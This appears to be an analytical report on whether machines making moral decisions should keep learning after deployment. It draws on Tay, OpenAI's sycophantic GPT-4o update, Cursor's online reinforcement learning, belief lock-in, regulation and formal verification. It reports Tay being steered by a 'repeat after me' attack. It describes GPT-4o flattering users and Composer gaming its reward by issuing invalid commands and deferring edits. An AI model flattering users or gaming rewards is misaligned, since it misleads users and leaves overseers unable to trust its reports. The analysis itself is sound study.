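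Microsoft's chatbot Tay was soon praising Hitler and abusing feminists. The company withdrew it within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

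Simple repetition, rather than learning from the public, may explain part of Tay's racism. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that when users wrote "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever came next, which a program can do without learning anything. If the nursing-home robot had such a function, a visitor could make it insult a patient on its first day, and freezing its parameters would not prevent this.

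Tay probably did more than repeat users, since eWeek reported that it began by parroting them and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. Those posts could have come from changed parameters, from stored conversations, or from Tay's response to the hostile message it had just received. To separate these causes, someone would have to send Tay the same neutral messages from new accounts before and after the attack, and then again with its stored conversations deleted. If the last set of replies were still more offensive than the first, the attack would probably have changed its parameters. Microsoft's statements and the press coverage establish that users caused the output, but not how much of it Tay had learned.

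Some commentators compared Tay with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. Santa Clara University notes that some media coverage called XiaoIce nicer or kinder. XiaoIce had talked to 15 million people by the time Tay launched, so talking with a large public does not by itself ruin a chatbot. But the two chatbots differed in language, platform and users, and any of these might explain why they behaved differently.

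According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft briefly released Tay again by accident on 30 March, during testing, and it posted about drugs. This is weak evidence that anything from its first day had persisted, because the remarks about drugs could have come from its original training data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changes the language models behind ChatGPT through separate updates, which its staff test before release. In the year after launching GPT-4o in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how one update, possibly the last of these five, made the model sycophantic.

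OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so even a few days of bad advice could affect many people.

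To make an update, OpenAI takes a pre-trained base model, trains it on ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's written principles, and appeal to users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

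A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true for any w above about 0.43. At a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. At 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Nobody's moral standard has changed between the two cases, and neither has any user's opinion. The developer has only changed how much the opinions count.

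The update generally did well in evaluations on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. Asking users whether they liked the model was a particularly poor way to detect sycophancy, since people tend to like a flattering model. OpenAI has since promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

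GPT-4o was frozen between updates, but its users helped change it because their ratings were used to train the next version. Earlier versions also had some influence, since the ratings were of ChatGPT's own answers and existing models can write some of the ideal responses. This fits the idea that a series of frozen versions forms one slow learner. It is only a weak case of self-influenced value change, though, because OpenAI's account gives no evidence that earlier versions made people fonder of flattery. People may have liked it just as much before they used ChatGPT.

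Keeping separate versions made the mistake easier to undo. OpenAI still had the old parameters and could restore them, whereas a learner that overwrote its parameters after every conversation could not be rolled back unless somebody had saved copies. But a rollback does not reverse the effects a model has already had, so it would not restore the job of a user who had quit on the sycophantic version's advice.

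OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI could measure how much the ratings contributed by training versions with all eight combinations of the three changes, but the post-mortem reports no such comparison. The company is even less certain about memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but, on the evidence OpenAI had, did not increase it broadly.

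### Written values and trained behaviour

OpenAI bases one of its reward signals on its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update. The updated model was sycophantic anyway, and OpenAI concedes that stating its goals is not enough without strong tests of whether a model meets them.

Revising such a document changes the official standard without changing a model's parameters. To apply the new standard to a model, the developer has to incorporate it into the reward signals, the examples of ideal responses or the system prompt.

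The history of a company's value document is therefore poor evidence of how its models' values changed. The document may change while the models stay the same, or, as in April 2025, the models may change in a way that violates the document. To find out whether a revision made a difference, a researcher would need to put the same questions to a model trained before it and one trained after it. Even then, the later model would usually differ in other ways, because developers combine many changes in one update.

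### Products retrained every few hours

Some companies retrain a model on live use far more often. The code editor Cursor includes a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next action and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how Cursor trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of this data.

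In the simplified version that Jain gives, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25 per cent. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

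The update follows the gradient of the expected reward J,

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π_θ(a | s) · R(s, a)]

where s is the state of the code, a the suggestion and R the reward. In effect, training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula is valid only if the suggestions came from the current version of the model. After each step, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users and collect fresh decisions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Here the distinction between training and deployment breaks down, because deployment is how Cursor obtains its training data. While this process continues, there is no time T at which learning ends.

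Code suggestions have little moral content, but the nursing-home robot could learn in the same way from patients who approve of its reports or object to them. With Tab's rewards, it would tell the family whenever it estimated the chance of approval at above 25 per cent. Because privacy is at stake, the designer might prefer a threshold of 90 per cent, which requires rewards of 0.1 for approval and −0.9 for an objection. The robot would learn from patients' reactions how likely they were to approve, but it could never learn from them that the threshold was wrong, so designers fix part of the moral standard even in a system that learns all day.

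The simplified formula also does not reward the model for changing its users, because the distribution of states s in the formula does not depend on θ. A suggestion that gradually made programmers less critical would earn no extra reward for doing so. This removes one incentive for manipulation, as does the myopic objective that Carroll and colleagues describe, but programmers may still become less critical as a side effect.

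Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each version is fixed while people use it, but someone who uses Composer for a month is using a model that continues to learn. Cursor tests every version for serious regressions before release. In an A/B test, Composer's code was 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the project, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

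Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Without a correction, it would have made far fewer edits. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward.

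The second trick would cause problems in a care home. A robot that lost points for wrong decisions but not for asking for help could learn to refer every question to a nurse, even urgent ones, and its record would show no wrong decisions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are more likely than a simulation to expose such tricks, because they want their work done and will notice when it isn't. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Their argument depends largely on that condition, because live feedback is better at catching faults that annoy users than faults they enjoy. A programmer can see that a command has failed, whereas many users of the sycophantic GPT-4o were pleased with it.

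These cases do not show how common live learning is or how often it goes wrong. Tay and GPT-4o became well known because they failed in public, while Cursor chose to write about methods that had improved its product. Jain states that most other providers train on static data or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. That fits the pattern of learning first and then keeping the model fixed, but it is one company's description of its competitors. Counting failures does not help much either. If exactly one of OpenAI's five major updates had gone wrong, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.5 to 72 per cent, even if we generously treat the five as a random sample.

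### Feedback between models and their users' beliefs

Updates could also change what the public believes, so that a later model learns from opinions an earlier one helped form. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop can entrench beliefs until alternatives almost disappear. They support the idea with a formal model, a simulation and data from real conversations.

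In the formal model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. Each makes independent measurements with random error. The AI gives people's combined beliefs weight λ₁, and people give the AI's belief weight λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source even though it has learned from them, so they count their own evidence again when the AI passes it back. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

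One unit of evidence returns from a trip through the loop as

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units. If this number is 0.9, the echoes add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. People become overconfident, but new measurements can still correct them. If the number is 1.1, each echo is larger than the last, and the errors in the earliest measurements eventually outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues prove that above 1 the group almost never reaches the truth, while at or below 1 it almost surely does. (Their theorem as printed refers to people's private estimates, which always approach the truth because they depend only on a person's own measurements. It presumably means the combined beliefs.)

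With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But the researchers note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large group does not guarantee lock-in. In the model, freezing the AI before anyone uses it sets λ₁ to 0 and breaks the loop. Periodic retraining on users' beliefs restores the loop. The result also assumes that everyone is trying to measure a true value. People dispute whether one exists for privacy in a nursing home, but even without one, a group could lose the variety of opinion it needs to reconsider its norms.

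In the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with different opinions on each of four controversial topics. The same model played an authority that summarised everybody's opinions and presented the summary to them as expertise. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, opinions began balanced around the middle and were tightly clustered near 0.9 after 200 rounds. Real people might not follow an authority so readily. Because one model played every part, the convergence may partly reflect that model's leanings. The simulated people also received no new evidence that could have changed their minds.

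The real conversations come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. They focused mainly on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo.

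They then asked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden turn on that date would suggest that the new version contributed to it. On their main measure, they found a downward turn at all three switches they had data for, although the other measures gave mixed results for one switch. They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users and found that diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

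This is suggestive, but it falls short of evidence of lock-in. The data record what people wrote about, not what they believed, and someone could mention fewer moral concepts without giving up any moral opinion. People might also bring different requests to a new version because it is better at different tasks. Even a proven fall in diversity would not show that training on text from users the chatbot had influenced was the cause, since the researchers could not see what went into each version. Qiu and colleagues say they are unsure why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

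### Rules on systems that continue to learn

The law affects a manufacturer's choice between fixing a system and letting it learn. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, after any substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* page includes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

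The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product legislation. Article 43 is not in the postponed sections, but an assessment checks a system against the postponed requirements, so the exception for continued learning will have little practical effect before those dates. The regulation's explanation of its changes to Article 43 does not mention any change to that exception.

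Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave older designs alone. A company whose robot follows an outdated privacy norm might hesitate to redesign it if doing so made all the obligations apply. It is less clear whether a change the robot learned for itself would count as a design change.

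The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the exception fits with the EU's separate rules on medical devices, and in particular whether a device needs another assessment each time it adapts by itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives guidance on plans that manufacturers can submit with a device. Such a plan has three parts: the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one, though some other modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical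 Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

Both arrangements permit learning if the manufacturer can say beforehand what will change. This works well for a device that will become more accurate as data accumulate, but less well for moral change, because people rarely know which of their norms they will abandon. If the nursing-home robot fell under such rules, its manufacturer could plan for it to learn what time each patient prefers reports to go out, but probably would not have planned for patients to reject the reports altogether. The manufacturer might try instead to specify a procedure under which the robot stops informing families if most patients object in an independent yearly survey. The procedure would still cover only objections to practices that somebody had thought to include in the survey.

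## Arguments for and against fixing a moral agent's behaviour

The main engineering argument for a fixed moral agent is that people can check it before they rely on it. Regulators who ask a manufacturer to specify future changes have the same aim, since they want to know what they are approving.

### What a proof about a fixed agent covers

Testing shows how a machine behaved in the situations that somebody tried, while formal verification can cover every situation in a mathematical model of the machine. In model checking, a common verification method, a program searches all possible runs of a system for one that breaks a stated property. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies this method to a consequence engine, a component that simulates the outcome of each action open to a robot and allows only the least harmful ones.

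The engine came from earlier work by Winfield and others on a robot that sees people walking towards a hole. An outcome might score 0 if a person is safe, 4 if the robot collides with them and 10 if they fall in. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it may bump into someone to keep them out of the hole. In tests with small robots standing in for people, it saved the person every time when only one was in danger. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

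Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid to obtain proofs as well as test results. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. One of the two people fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent. They did prove that if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that this person had fallen in.

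They also checked the engine on its own, with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, which gives 16 possibilities per action and

16⁴ = 65,536

altogether. In all of them, the engine selected an action that put a person in the hole only if every other action did so too.

If the engine had kept revising its scores from experience, this proof would have covered only the scores it had when the researchers ran the check. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) therefore describes learning as inherently hard to verify.

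But designers may need to fix only part of a system. The same paper describes ETHAN, an agent that ranks plans by the ethical principles they violate. A separate planner proposes the plans. ETHAN's designers proved that it chooses a plan that violates a principle only if all the other available plans are worse. The planner can keep learning without invalidating this proof, but the proof does not guarantee good plans. If the planner learned to propose only harmful plans, ETHAN would choose the least harmful one, and the proof would still hold.

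Nallur objects in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that this kind of verification assumes a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. He seems to be wrong about the plan, since ETHAN chooses among several, but his point about context is good. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield concede that their engine judges an outcome equally bad whatever the circumstances. They consider this too simple for many situations, especially for home robots that must balance privacy against reporting, as the nursing-home robot must.

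A proof also cannot show that the designers chose the right property. Suppose the nursing home's staff agree that waking a patient is slightly bad and that escaping a fire is very good. They also approve a rule that the robot may never use something bad as a means to something good. Each looks reasonable by itself, but together they forbid the robot to wake a patient to get her out of a burning building. A model checker could reveal this before anyone was hurt, but only if somebody thought to check what the robot would do in a fire.

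Validation checks whether the standard itself is right, for example by comparing a machine's choices with those of ethicists, as the Andersons did. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) calls this comparison an ethical Turing test. Fixing a machine preserves the proofs about its program, but the test's evidence that the program is morally acceptable can still go out of date.

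### Changing one line of code

A second argument for fixing is that hostile users cannot retrain a machine that has stopped learning. Fixing Tay's parameters would have protected it if users corrupted it by retraining it, but people can also corrupt a machine without changing its parameters.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots. One played a person who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, her assistant, knew the answer and inferred her choice from the direction she walked. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. In its ethical version, it pointed to the correct button whenever she headed for the wrong one.

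The researchers then changed the line of code that calculates how desirable an outcome is. The assistant now went straight to the correct button itself, and sometimes got in her way. After another change to the same line, it pointed her to the wrong button whenever she was heading for the correct one. This aggressive version used the ethical version's value with the sign reversed. Such a change need not be malicious. Nallur says a typing error could reverse the priorities of another robot by Vanderelst and Winfield.

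The assistant followed predetermined ethical rules, so switching off learning could not have protected it. Switching off an agent's learning guards against people who can only talk to it or rate its behaviour, but does little against someone who can edit its program.

Vanderelst and Winfield also worry about settings that let users or support engineers adjust a robot's ethics, and would prefer to hard-code the ethics instead. To guard against hackers, they consider encrypting the rules, or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server and run without explicit ethics if authentication fails. They doubt that these measures would stop a determined attacker, and conclude that the risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots at all. An earlier version of the paper (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) still advocated ethical robots but called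 for legislation to prevent misuse.

One argument is that explicit ethics are uniquely vulnerable because a few rules control so much of the robot's behaviour. But an equally small change could corrupt some learned policies, even though their moral content is spread over many parameters. An agent that has learned a value for every action normally picks the action with the highest value, and an attacker could make it pick the one with the lowest. The result might be useless behaviour rather than cruelty, depending on what the values measure.

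In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) point out that machines without ethical reasoning are open to error and corruption too, and that ethical reasoning could make some of them more resilient. However, they add that a corrupted machine that is good at explaining itself might persuade people to accept its misconduct.

The security argument supports strict control over who may change a robot. It is a weaker argument for never changing one, because making a robot impossible to alter would stop people who want to improve its behaviour as well as hackers.

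### Tracing and assigning responsibility

When a robot that stopped learning before deployment makes a mistake, investigators can give it the same input again and examine its response. A robot that keeps learning may have changed since the mistake, so it may respond differently.

The obvious reply is to save copies of the agent as it learns. QSOM's table and two maps contain 2,934 numbers, so at four bytes each, a copy takes up about 12 kilobytes, and hourly copies would fill only about 100 megabytes a year. But hourly copies of the two-billion-parameter model that Tennant and colleagues trained would fill about 35 terabytes a year, at two bytes per parameter. The manufacturer could instead store the model's experiences and repeat the training when necessary, but in a nursing home this would mean keeping detailed records of the patients.

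Knowing what caused a mistake does not determine who is responsible for it. Vanderelst and Winfield hold that robots are tools and that humans are always responsible for what robots do. If a robot that keeps learning after deployment makes a mistake, the people responsible might include the designers who chose its update rule, the nurses who supervised it and the patients who rated it. The behaviour of a robot that stops learning before deployment is easier to attribute to the people who trained it.

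Freezing makes it harder to assign responsibility for failing to update the robot, though. If patients began objecting to reports a year ago, somebody should have updated the robot by now. The manufacturer may say that the home never passed on the complaints, and the home may say that it had no access to the software. Both can show that they did nothing to the robot, but the failure was that nobody updated it.

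### Revision as part of moral competence

One argument against fixing an agent's behaviour is that designers make mistakes. Cave and colleagues note that flaws in the principles or training examples can lead a machine to unacceptable rules, and that individually small mistakes become serious when the same system operates worldwide. If 10,000 robots each make 20 reports a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, there will be 200 wrong reports a day. Human carers might make just as many mistakes, but they would not all make the same one. However, uniformity also lets the developer correct every robot with one update, so the harm from a mistake depends largely on how soon somebody notices it.

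Some philosophers would object to fixing the behaviour of even a machine that made no mistakes, because they hold that moral competence includes the capacity to learn. This idea is central to developmental and virtue-based accounts. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) follow Aristotle, for whom a young person lacks practical wisdom and acquires it by practising the virtues. A virtuous person tries to choose better the next time a similar situation arises. The researchers see this lifelong learning as a reason to base machine ethics on virtue, because a machine could in principle adapt through continuous learning. They also admit that a machine's makers will often not know the right choice, which strengthens the case for letting the machine improve.

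One proposal is to train artificial moral agents in role-playing games like *Papers, Please*. The player is an immigration officer who earns money by checking documents correctly and has a family to feed. Illegal entrants offer bribes, and after about 30 applicants a spy asks to be let in to help overthrow a corrupt government. The moral conflicts arise gradually from routine work, much as they do in a nursing home. But because the game is a training environment, a designer could adopt this proposal and still fix the agent's behaviour before deployment.

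A virtue is a trait of character and so has to be fairly stable, which weakens the appeal to virtue as an argument for continual learning. We would not call a carer honest if her honesty depended on the tips she received last week. Much of what an honest person keeps learning is how to be honest in unfamiliar circumstances, and a machine with fixed parameters can do some of this, but not all, by using new input and stored memory. For example, a nurse who comes to believe that she has valued openness too highly and privacy too little has changed her standard, not just applied the old one to a new case.

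The argument from virtue also depends on how much one expects of an artificial moral agent. A machine that can never reconsider its values falls short of being a complete moral agent. But this report uses the term to mean a machine that takes moral considerations into account, and a fixed machine can do that without being virtuous, as long as someone corrects it when necessary.

### Revision by the machine or by an institution

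Who should do the correcting depends partly on one's view of morality. Cave and colleagues describe morality as both a standard for individual decisions and a social system in which people ask each other for reasons, apologise and offer reparations. States and corporations presumably feel no remorse, but they sometimes apologise too. They can do so because they own property they can offer as reparation and have members who can feel remorse on their behalf. Cave and colleagues suggest that a machine's owners or designers might apologise for it within a suitable legal or social framework.

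The capacity to revise could be shared similarly. The robot would supply a record of its decisions and of patients' objections, and the nursing home and manufacturer would decide whether to change its norms. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, tries to bridge capacity-based and practice-based approaches to moral agency. A robot that depends on others for revision seems deficient if moral agency rests only on the agent's own capacities, but an approach based on human practices makes it easier to count the people who correct the robot as part of what makes its conduct moral.

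An institution has a clear advantage over a learning algorithm because people can accept the institution's decisions as legitimate even when they disagree. Cave and colleagues mention courts, votes, mediation and public consultation as ways of reaching such decisions. QSOM has no equivalent, since it follows the rewards whether or not the people who set them were entitled to do so.

But institutions are slow, and the people in them may lose the skills they need. Cave and colleagues apply the writer Tim Harford's account of the automation paradox to ethics. On this account, automation conceals people's incompetence and lets their skills decay, then tends to fail in the unusual cases where those skills matter most. After ten years of leaving decisions about privacy to a robot, nurses might be poorly prepared to say what its next rule should be. Cave and colleagues warn that, in the worst case,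 people would no longer know what it meant for the machine to fail. A continual learner could make this worse by adapting without anyone being consulted.

Moral disagreement also complicates central updates. Some value pluralists think certain moral conflicts have no single correct solution. Cave and colleagues fear that one widely used algorithm could then impose its programmers' values on everyone, perhaps by accident. If patients in two towns disagree about privacy and neither group is mistaken, separate learners could adapt to each town. Local settings could also do this, but Vanderelst and Winfield want to remove such settings for security. A designer can't fully satisfy the demands for both local adaptation and security. Giving each home a few options the manufacturer has already checked would be a reasonable compromise, although it leaves out any norm the manufacturer didn't think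 of.

### A fixed procedure for supervised revision

A middle position is to let a machine's norms change but fix the procedure for changing them. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a limited version. Its system stores values as a set of rules or a model, and each context has an update and a logical formula called a guard. When the machine is in that context, the guard becomes true and the system changes the relevant part of its rules. Designers can use model checking to verify that the system preserves key values of the people affected in every context.

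The nursing-home robot might have one update for emergencies, another for the night and another for patients who have withdrawn consent. If it had ten updates and each could be on or off independently, there would be

2¹⁰ = 1,024

sets of rules to check, which is feasible for a computer. This gives the robot more flexibility than a single set of rules without giving up the proof. But the designers write both the guards and the updates in advance, so the robot as a whole is still a fixed mapping. It can switch to its emergency rules during a fire, but it cannot adopt a norm that nobody wrote down.

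When a norm arises that nobody foresaw, people have to update the robot while it is in use. They could require every new version to pass the same checks as the old one, but then who chooses the properties to check? Fisher, Collins and colleagues note in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that in safety-critical industries, engineers often verify a system against requirements that a regulator sets, a process known as certification. Those requirements may also become outdated, and then somebody has to revise them.

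A yearly survey of patients, for example, leads to the regress. Suppose the robot stops informing families only if at least two-thirds of patients object. This year 60 of 100 object, so nothing changes. The 60 complain that the threshold is too high, but the procedure cannot address this complaint. If the manufacturer can lower the threshold, patients will want to know who supervises the manufacturer. If a committee supervises it, they may ask who chooses the committee's members.

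A procedure that can amend itself has the same problem. If patients could change the threshold by a two-thirds vote, the 60 still could not lower it, but 67 could raise it to 90 per cent. After a few years, most of the residents bound by that decision would not have taken part in it. If the robot can influence how patients vote, the procedure is also riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

Human institutions face the same regress, yet people do not usually conclude that all courts and parliaments are illegitimate. At some point these institutions rely on a practice that no further rule guarantees, such as public criticism, protest or officials' refusal to carry out an order. So the regress shows that a fixed procedure can't guarantee acceptable values, but it doesn't show that such procedures are useless.

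A nurse who comes to think a rule is cruel can refuse to apply it before anyone has amended it, but the robot will keep applying the rule until people use the revision procedure to stop it. Supervised revision therefore needs a way for people to suspend a rule immediately, even if changing it takes a year. People could abuse this power too, but someone who could only restrict the robot's reports, for example, would do less damage than someone who could write new rules for it.

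### Whether self-improving systems are within the field's scope

These arguments mostly concern machines whose makers control every change, but critics from AI safety have considered more powerful machines. Shulman and colleagues, for instance, argued that the usual assumptions of machine ethics fail for an agent that can rewrite its own architecture. If so, a method that works for an eldercare robot may be inadequate for a self-improving system.

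Machine ethicists can reply that they never set out to solve this problem. GenEth produces a rule about duties, and no version of it can redesign itself. On this view, most machine-ethics papers leave out self-modification because the systems the researchers were building could not modify themselves, and it would be unfair to fault the work for that omission.

The reply is sound for a tool that is actually bounded. Whether it is depends on where people use it and what they connect it to, as well as on how it learned. A fixed language model that only answers questions about privacy is fairly well bounded. It is no longer bounded if its owner lets it edit files and train its successor, even though its moral training has not changed.

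How broadly machine ethicists define their field also matters. Cave and colleagues distinguish a broad sense, which covers any attempt to build autonomous machines that behave in an ethically acceptable way, from a narrower one, which covers only machines that can reason ethically. A self-improving system clearly belongs to the field in the broad sense. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) write in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that machine ethics and value alignment overlap, and that from the perspective of machine ethics, any machine aligned with human values would qualify as an artificial moral agent. If so, machine ethicists can hardly treat the stability of an aligned machine's values as a problem for another field.

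Knoks and Slavkovik also propose a criterion that helps clarify what machine ethicists can claim about a frozen agent. They call a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour moral if the policy behind it is morally good, right or fitting. For these terms to apply, the agent needs a moral reward function that is distinct from its other goals. The morally best policy is then the one that earns the most moral reward.

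Knoks and Slavkovik test the criterion on three designs. The first, an agent by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, has a moral reward function in the form of a hidden ethical utility. If that utility happens to favour killing, killing three people counts as the morally right act. The second, a version of Pac-Man by Noothigattu and colleagues, learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. Its learned rewards mix the game's aims with moral penalties, so Knoks and Slavkovik find no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral. The third, recent work by Rodriguez-Soto and others, does better because each value has its own reward function, but its weakness is that it ranks the values the same way in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

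The case of killing shows how limited the criterion is. Given a standard, designers can use it to determine when moral terms apply to a policy, but a bad standard can meet the criterion as easily as a good one. Knoks and Slavkovik leave the choice of standard to substantive ethical theories, but insist that designers should prefer agents whose verdicts people can explain by specific reasons. This would also make revision easier, because an outdated reason is easier to correct than a single number that combines all the reasons.

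Knoks and Slavkovik's criterion can be extended to norms that change after training, which they do not discuss. When patients start objecting to reports, a new moral reward function replaces the old one, and the frozen robot's policy may no longer be the morally best. A continual learner doesn't automatically meet the criterion either, because while it is adapting, its policy may not be the best under either function.
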